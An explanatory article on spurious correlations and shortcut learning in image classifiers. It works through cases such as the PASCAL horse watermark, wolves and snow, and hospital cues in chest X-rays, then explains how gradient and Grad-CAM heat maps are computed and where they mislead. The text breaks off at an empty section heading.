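# Spurious correlations in image models: why they respond to irrelevant parts of a picture

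## What a spurious correlation is, and why image data are full of them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the label a model must predict. The link holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere, because the feature is not what makes the label correct. Image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories, easily learn such links. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures may respond to the grass and then misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

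Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to read, count and calculate, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people concluded that no trickery was involved, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then looked for the explanation. His book *Clever Hans* describes tests in which he showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten, who bent forward slightly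 after asking a question. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten unknowingly gave a small upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw it.

Hans's answers at the exhibitions were correct, but spectators were wrong to infer that he could do arithmetic, because a questioner who knew the answer was always in view. Pfungst's earlier tests with smaller blinders show that a partly removed cue can also mislead. In 39 of those 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted these doubtful cases as tests without sight, which made it seem that the horse did not need to see anyone.

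### A worked example with four groups

Suppose someone collects 1,000 photographs of birds, half waterbirds and half landbirds, to train a classifier to tell the two apart. The shape of the bill is a core feature, meaning that it belongs to the labelled object itself. The water behind a duck is a spurious feature, or cue, because it tends to accompany the object but isn't part of it. In this collection, 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background, water or land, so the classifier could use the very simple rule that water means waterbird.

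*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides such data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, which gives four groups here.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 475 | 100% |
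| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 0%. Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so it barely reflects the two mismatched groups, which make up only 5% of the pictures. On a balanced set with 250 photographs in each group, the rule scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Its accuracy always equals the share of birds on the matching background, so it would score 10% at a site where only a tenth of them matched. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. "Water means waterbird" is a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and succeeds on ordinary test data but fails when the correlation breaks. Trained networks seldom rely on the background alone. One that Sagawa and colleagues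 trained on composite pictures of birds reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the collection before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. A second rule, based on the bill instead of the water, would err only where the bill is hidden, in 5% of the photographs in every group. Both rules would score about 95% on the held-out pictures, so average accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The bill rule would still score 95% on balanced backgrounds.

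The held-out pictures do contain a few ducks on land, so a tester who had recorded every background could score the groups separately and find the fault. Usually nobody has recorded the backgrounds or even thought to. Accuracy estimates for such small groups are also imprecise. For example, a measured accuracy of 60% on 25 photographs has a standard error of about ten percentage points. And if every bird in the collection had stood on its matching background, a tester could not have used the held-out pictures to tell the two rules apart, even with careful annotation.

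Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy case of that extreme kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, so it had learned location. At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on new data from the same source, and only some of those keep working when the data change in ways that leave the task the same. Shortcuts are rules that work on new data from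 the same source but fail after such a change. Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a principle from the study of animals, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

The nesting also separates shortcuts from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training pictures and already does badly on new pictures from the same source. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to change the model's output, whereas a shortcut fails on unaltered photographs. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the alterations act on patterns that predict the label well. A backdoor is a cue planted by an attacker, who might add a small coloured patch to some training pictures and give them all the same label. *Navigating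 Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the patch as a spurious feature introduced with hostile intent.

### Labels that apply to the whole picture

Models can learn shortcuts from photographs partly because the labels leave out some of what the photographs show. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) discusses a picture from ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of labelled photographs. The picture is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and shows a person posing with a fish they caught. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person". The label "tench" therefore applies to the whole picture, including the hands, the face and the riverbank, and nothing in the data marks which pixels show the fish. A caption from the web names more things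 but doesn't locate them either.

Labelled images don't indicate which part of the picture the label describes, and a standard classifier starts training without any representation of objects, backgrounds or causes. If hands appear in most pictures of tench and few pictures of other things, hands are evidence for the label "tench" in the training data.

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A common input size of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 numbers. The encoder, which is the larger part of the model, uses many layers of arithmetic to turn these into a much shorter list, typically some hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the representation. For each category, the model multiplies every entry in the representation by a weight and adds up the products. The category with the highest sum is the answer.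 Training adjusts the weights throughout the model to lower the average error on labelled pictures. If one entry is higher when the picture shows water and another is higher when it shows a flat bill, the weights in the final sum determine how much each contributes to the answer "waterbird". A representation can therefore contain plenty of information about the background while the answer depends on it only a little. A heat map marks the regions of a picture to which some method attributes a model's output.

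Programmers used to write feature-extraction code by hand. Bell and Wang point out that this required them to state which aspects of the data they considered relevant. Now training selects those aspects from whatever the dataset contains.

Some spurious correlations in image data reflect the world. Ducks spend more time on water than sparrows, and insects sit on flowers. Steinmann and colleagues call these correlations world-induced. They call others sampling-induced because they come from how people gather the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful sampling would break the link between signature and label, but a perfectly faithful sample of the world would still show most ducks on water. This is one reason to doubt that larger datasets alone will solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues observed that even large, varied datasets usually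 offer many opportunities for shortcuts.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Almost everyone would agree that a pond is not part of a duck, but there is less agreement on why the correlation between them should be called spurious. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or through a third variable that influences both of the others. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and night light therefore vary together, though neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious by the causal standard, but it is also stable, and someone could predict the tides reasonably well from the light.

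Some machine-learning papers keep the causal wording. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) attributes many such correlations to confounders, the third variables just mentioned, and infers that they will shift when natural conditions do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which concerns language-model agents that call on external tools, divides each input into causal features and an attribute that correlates with the label but is not causally related to the task. In a photograph, neither the pixels that show a flat bill nor those that show a pond cause a bird to be a waterbird. The causal claim has to be about the bird itself, since a duck carried to a car park is still a waterbird. Steinmann and colleagues accordingly put the bird's own characteristics at the root of their diagram, as the cause of both its habitat and its category, which is why the two correlate.

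A spurious correlation can also be defined purely statistically, without reference to causes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, with y as the quantity to predict. Beyond what c carries, s carries information about y in the training data but none in deployment, where s ⊥ y | c. This makes spuriousness depend on where the model is used, so the same background could be spurious in one country and not in another. If the bill always reveals the kind of bird, then water adds no information once the bill is known, even in the training data, and the definition no longer applies, although a network could still rely on the water.

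In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from the groups instead, calling an attribute spurious when it does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label, as water does when a few landbirds stand in front of it. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. If all 1,000 birds had stood in front of matching backgrounds, water would have occurred with only one label, but the correlation would have been just as spurious.

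Steinmann and colleagues define spurious correlations relative to a task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study, similarly describes patterns that predict the label in training but are irrelevant to the target function. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what is relevant. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that if the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would become the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

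Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and propose one based on the model's behaviour. They take pairs of pictures that differ in one feature and agree in another, and compare how often the model gives both pictures the same answer with how often they truly share a label. A model that relies wrongly on water will give different answers for a duck on a pond and a duck on a lawn, although the two share a label, and the gap between the two rates measures that reliance. The feature with the larger gap is a shortcut relative to the other. They prove that if a task has a core feature, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. This seems too broad to help much in diagnosis, because even a classifier that failed only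 on blurred photographs would count as having a shortcut.

Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded the reasons each one gave for objecting to a correlation, sometimes more than one. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, and in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task. Social or ethical harm was a reason in 80 papers, and 53 papers said that a human would not use the cue. Only 12 relied on causality. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer or user expects of the model and is seldom a property of the data alone. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly conceded in 2020 that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang also find that researchers who object that a correlation will not generalise rarely specify which new data they have in mind, which is a gap because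 no correlation holds in every conceivable collection.

These standards can conflict on a single picture. Suppose a classifier must tell camels from cows, the two animals are equally common, and desert appears in 90% of camel photographs and 10% of cow photographs. Seeing desert then multiplies the odds of "camel" by nine. Suppose also that in a dusty desert picture, the visible outline favours "cow" by three to one. If outline and background are independent evidence, the combined odds are three to one for "camel". A classifier that answers "camel" will be right on about three such pictures in four, so ignoring the desert would be a mistake. But in a region where cows and camels alike stand on sand, the desert carries no information, and the same calculation gets three such pictures in four wrong.

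The desert is spurious in both places by the causal standard, since sand does not make an animal a camel, but only in the second by the standard of generalisation. Whether it is irrelevant to a developer depends on whether they want the animal named or the whole scene described. The human standard is not decisive either. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, according to the evidence that Geirhos and colleagues review, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

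That last difference is probably the most useful for judging a classifier, because it concerns how the classifier uses context and leaves open whether context is ever legitimate evidence. The desert is a spurious feature even where it helps, because it isn't part of the camel and its correlation with the label can fail. A classifier might use the desert to help identify a dusty outline as a camel, yet still correctly label a camel in plain view on a lawn. If it labels the camel on the lawn "cow" instead, it has taken a shortcut.

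## Case reports: classifiers that were right for the wrong reason

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and a classifier has to detect which of 20 kinds of object each one contains. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a successful classifier detected some of the horses by a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture. This shortcut had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The photographs came from an automatic crawl of the website Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

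The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than today's neural networks. It converts small edge patterns from all over a photograph into a list of numbers, adds separate lists for three strips and four quadrants of the picture, and multiplies the numbers by learned weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL pictures. They measured average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every picture that contains the object above every picture that doesn't. The two models scored almost the same on horses, with 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. On the other five kinds of animal (birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep), the Fisher vector model trailed by 13 to 35 percentage points.

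To examine individual decisions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the model's output back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the output, and plotting them produces a heat map. For the neural network, the heat map marked the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector model, it was strongest in the lower left corner of some pictures, where there was a tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

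Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited individual pictures. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse. They also compared the test set's horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector model found considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network showed little difference.

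Only one horse picture in five had the tag, so the tag can't account for the whole score. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, and there the model relied on the hurdles. It detected boats mainly by the water along the bottom of the picture, so a boat that covered some of the water could count as evidence against the answer "boat". Given a shipwreck on dry land, the model answered "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this reliance on context partly to the small and uniform training set and partly to the model's design. The model uses separate numbers for each area of the picture, which makes it easy to give weight to one corner. The neural network, by contrast, had already learned from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and for sorrel horses.

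### Grouping heat maps to find unexpected cues

A person who looks through heat maps one at a time may never reach the revealing ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps for one class into groups. It first shrinks each heat map to a small grid, such as 20 by 20, and links it to the heat maps that resemble it most. A matrix W has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each heat map's number of links on its diagonal. The difference L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of heat maps with no links to the rest. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which push these eigenvalues slightly above zero. A sudden jump from one eigenvalue to the next, called an eigengap, then indicates how many groups there are. A person still has to look at examples from each group to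 decide what they have in common.

For the Fisher vector model, the horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the heat maps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The tag accounted for the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, because its place on the shrunken grid depends on the picture's shape. The same analysis found only one main group in the photographs themselves and only one in the neural network's heat maps. The four groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector model reached its answers, not just differences among the photographs.

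SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked like the sounder model. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded oblong photographs by repeating their edge pixels. On aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network used as evidence for an aeroplane. Padding the photographs differently strongly changed its output. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. Checking the original photographs would not have revealed the cue either, because the researchers had created it themselves while preparing the data.

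A tag that always sits near the same corner is fairly easy to find with SpRAy, because the heat maps that mark it look alike. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, used SpRAy to sort pictures into groups before trying to correct biased classifiers. They report that it struggled when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the correlation.

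### Huskies, wolves and snow

Another classifier, often cited beside the horse example, told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose for an experiment on people, which they describe in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lapuschkin and colleagues cite it without explaining this, as do Delzer and Bender, so a reader could easily take the flaw for an accident.

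Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had developed LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an input a prediction depended on, and they wanted to know whether such explanations help people to recognise a bad classifier. They selected 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

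The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The classifier had misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the influential regions, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

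Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named the snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures again, but the increase from 12 to 25 is probably too large for that to be the main reason. The experiment is evidence that a heat map can help trained people notice a very simple shortcut. It doesn't show whether a wolf classifier trained on an ordinary collection of pictures would rely on snow.

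*Why Should I Trust You?* also contains an unstaged case, though it involves text rather than images. A classifier of newsgroup posts scored 94.0% on the standard test set, while a version without many of its unreliable word features scored 88.6%. But on a separate collection of texts about religion, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version scored 69.0%.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

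Many of the unstaged cases come from medical imaging. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

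A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. This is probably because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection but only 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray would have an AUC of 0.861. The same rule would be useless within a single hospital, because it would rank every patient there equally.

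Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH pictures and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cutting off the corners would not have hidden the X-rays' origin, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

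One network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that another uses the hospital to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new pictures from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana pictures |
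|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals grew, the network did better on pictures from those hospitals and worse on pictures from Indiana. The Indiana collection has only 39 pneumonia cases, so each of its figures is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, but the pattern is the same whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This experiment is the most convincing part of the study, because only the correlation between hospital and disease changed.

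Training and using a model at a single hospital would not necessarily remove such cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues learned this only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards.

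Testing a model at another hospital would not expose some of these cues. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains often appear in the NIH X-rays with this diagnosis. A network that detects drains could score well wherever doctors use them, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Similarly, dermatologists tend to measure the skin lesions that worry them, so a classifier can use a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer when it reflects the doctor's suspicion.

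### COVID-19 models and the source of the picture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way. They took 408 positive X-rays from an online repository, which had gathered them from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Each source supplied only one label, so any consistent difference between them was a perfect cue for the diagnosis.

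The models did well on held-out pictures from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish pictures likewise did well on held-out pictures from that collection and badly on pictures from the other sources. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer, because the positive and negative pictures came from one region and one research team had published both sets. Simpler models did no better, so excess complexity was an unlikely cause of the drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not alone explain it.

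Heat maps of the models' decisions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture, and the arrows and other annotations found only in the web repository. As a second way to find cues, the researchers trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into pictures resembling the positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed text markers and altered the image borders.

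DeGrave and colleagues then tested two of the suspected cues. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative picture. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose in the picture that received the marker typical of positive pictures and fell in the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the picture also raised the odds, apparently because patients sat or stood differently in the two collections.

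That difference in position was also present in the Spanish data, so a model could use it and still perform well on outside data. If more men than women were infected, a model could also use the patient's sex, which networks detect well in X-rays from either collection. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. They infer this because the models lost half their performance on outside data and shared cues probably account for part of the rest, so the estimate is rougher than the one from the marker test.

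Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes markers and borders but leaves the contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built networks to detect these cues. They took 46,894 X-rays without any findings, assigned half at random to an artificial "positive" class, and altered the contrast or sharpness of that half. The alteration was the only thing a network trained on these pictures could learn to tell the classes apart. When such a network could also separate positive from negative X-rays in a real COVID-19 collection, the two classes must have differed in contrast or sharpness.

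On COVIDx, a large public collection, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, both scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. A diagnostic model that Zhang and colleagues trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on held-out pictures from that collection and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the other three. A model trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where both classes came from the same hospitals and months, scored 0.78 on its own held-out pictures and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. Someone who compared only the scores on held-out pictures would have chosen the COVIDx model, which did worse on other collections. But the two training collections differ in many ways, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap.

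G-AUDIT, a method described in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, likewise examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. For each recorded attribute, such as the clinic where a picture was taken, it estimates how much the attribute reveals about the label and how easily a model could detect it in the data. An attribute that is both informative and easy to detect is a potential shortcut. Because the method relies on records, it could have found the PASCAL tag only if somebody had already listed which pictures had one.

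### One disease as a cue for another

Many X-ray models learn to detect a dozen or more conditions at once, from patients who often have several of them. A model may then treat one condition as evidence for another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding a single condition to existing X-rays. Their program combines RoentGen, which generates synthetic chest X-rays, with a method for editing pictures according to a written request. Two radiology readers judged about 93% of 800 edited pictures realistic. For the six conditions the researchers went on to use, the requested condition was visible in 89% to 99% of cases.

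They started from X-rays without findings, added one condition and recorded how each model's predictions for other conditions changed. All four existing models they tested gave different scores for conditions they had not added. Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these increases may have been correct, because the edited pictures often showed an enlarged heart that the researchers hadn't requested, in 35% to 50% of cases for most conditions. This can't easily explain why predictions of a hernia changed after the researchers added fluid in the lungs. The models might also have responded to the general look of synthetic pictures, since Zhang and colleagues had found that their contrast detector separated RoentGen's pictures from real ones almost perfectly.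 But when Cooke and colleagues compared pixel intensities before and after editing, they found changes only in the region where each condition belongs and no major difference in the overall distribution.

Training a new network on real and edited pictures together reduced these cross-effects. On NIH test pictures, its AUC for hernia was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a model trained only on real NIH pictures. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it did better for five of the six conditions. But the edits had added only one condition at a time, and the new network tended to underestimate a condition when another was present, apparently because it had learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction.

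Models that analyse microscope images of tumours have a related problem. A study led by the University of Warwick used more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. It was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026 and summarised in Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*. Some of the models predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene BRAF. Such mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model could use signs of this instability to predict BRAF mutations and usually be right, but it would be wrong about tumours that had only one of the two.

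The Warwick team therefore measured accuracy within narrower groups, such as tumours that all had microsatellite instability or breast cancers that were all of high grade, and found that it fell substantially. A cue that is the same for every picture in a group can't help to tell them apart, which is also why Zech and colleagues scored each hospital separately. The team also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For certain tasks the models reached just over 80% accuracy, while grade alone reached about 75%. Unlike a copyright tag, microsatellite instability is a real property of the tumour and may matter to a doctor for other reasons, so it is spurious only when used to answer the question about BRAF.

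### How far the cases generalise

These cases show that shortcuts occur in models that passed the usual tests and in data that nobody had manipulated, but they don't show how common shortcuts are. A researcher who finds a classifier relying on a copyright tag has something to publish, while one who finds nothing odd usually does not. Researchers also choose which models to inspect. DeGrave and colleagues examined COVID-19 models because the developers had collected their data in a way that clearly risked introducing shortcuts.

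Several of the same studies include comparisons in which little went wrong. Before altering any disease rates, Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's own hospitals and outside ones, and found a significant drop in performance in three. In the other two, networks trained only on NIH or Mount Sinai data lost 0.025 and 0.046 of AUC in Indiana, drops too small to distinguish from chance with 39 cases. Zhang and colleagues found contrast and sharpness cues in one of the four real COVID-19 collections they screened. Neither proportion is a reliable estimate for medical imaging as a whole, since the researchers used the collections they could obtain.

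Testing many models under the same conditions is more informative than studying single cases. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from a hospital in Granada. Shortcuts are only one possible reason. The Spanish X-rays were hand-picked and already cropped, and they counted as positive only if a test within 24 hours confirmed the infection. In the British data, a positive test up to 14 days before or 28 days after the X-ray was enough. All ten models also learned from the same pictures, so their agreement shows more about the choice of design than about how often datasets contain a usable shortcut.

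Failing to find a spurious cue is also weak evidence that a classifier doesn't use one. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at heat maps for every PASCAL class but missed the aeroplane borders, and Zech and colleagues trained on images with reversed greyscale before noticing the reversal. Published cases may therefore exaggerate how often ordinary classifiers depend on striking cues, while leaving out less visible cues in models that someone has already checked.

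## What a heat map shows, and what it does not

Researchers used heat maps to find the horse tag and the COVID-19 X-ray markers, then confirmed both cues by editing pictures. The edits were necessary because a heat map can highlight a region that the model doesn't rely on. It can also highlight the right object when the model has learned the wrong rule. Both errors are easier to understand if you know how three common kinds of map are calculated: input gradients, Grad-CAM and attention maps.

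### Input gradients

An input gradient measures, for each number in the picture, how much a category's score would change if that number increased very slightly. For a picture x and a score S, it is the derivative ∂S/∂x. A program computes all its entries together by working backwards through the network from the score to the pixels, then draws large entries as bright spots.

In a model with two inputs and the score S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.1). If x₁ measures how much water is in the background and x₂ how flat the bill is, the map correctly marks the water. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture and describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the score equals the amount of water x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. For a picture with x = 3, the gradient is zero because slightly more or less water makes no difference, yet removing all the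 water would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients, a variant of the method, deals with this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplying the average for each input by the total change in that input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the total change of 3 gives 1, the full effect of the water. A simpler variant multiplies the ordinary gradient by the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture, and Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels.

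### Grad-CAM on a grid of four cells

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) objected in *Grad-CAM* that methods such as Guided Backpropagation produce nearly the same map for every category. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" closely resembled the map for "dog". Their alternative works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the channels from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns can be parts of objects and the grid still shows roughly where they are.

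Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the category's score y with respect to every cell of a channel. The average of these gradients is the channel's weight, α = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ for a channel A with Z cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero. A program enlarges the resulting grid, which has 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, and lays it over the picture.

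Suppose the last layer has only two channels of 2 by 2 cells, and the category is "waterbird". The "bird" channel is [4, 0; 0, 0] and the "water" channel is [0, 0; 3, 3], with a semicolon between the rows, so there is a bird at the top left and water along the bottom. If the averaged gradients are 0.5 for "bird" and 1 for "water", the weighted channels are [2, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 3, 3], which add up to [2, 0; 3, 3]. This sum has no negative cells, so it is the final map, and its brightest part is the water.

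If the score is just the sum of these cells, it is 8, the water contributes 6 of it, and the map accounts for the score exactly. Many networks have further layers, and the weights only approximate what those layers do, so removing the water could change the score by more or less than 6. Even an exact account of one score may not explain the answer, which depends on how the scores compare. If the water also added 6 to the score for "landbird", removing it would lower both scores equally and leave the answer unchanged.

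The map can also omit a region that matters. If the water channel had a weight of −1, as it might in the calculation for "landbird", the sum would be [2, 0; −3, −3] and the final map [2, 0; 0, 0]. The map would show only the bird, even though the water counted heavily against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other categories, and because maps that included them were worse at locating the object. Averaging the gradients can also hide a region. A channel with a gradient of 2 in one cell and −2 in another has an average of zero and disappears from the map, even if the score depends on it strongly. A cell's position is only a rough guide to where its information came from, because features computed at one part of an object can contain information from another part.

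Selvaraju and colleagues judged their Grad-CAM maps partly by how well they located objects in ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the largest highlighted area and compared it with a box drawn by hand. Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for maps made from input gradients. This is a reasonable test of a tool for finding objects but a flawed test of explanations. If a network relied on the water in a photograph, an accurate map would mark the water and count as an error.

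### Attention maps

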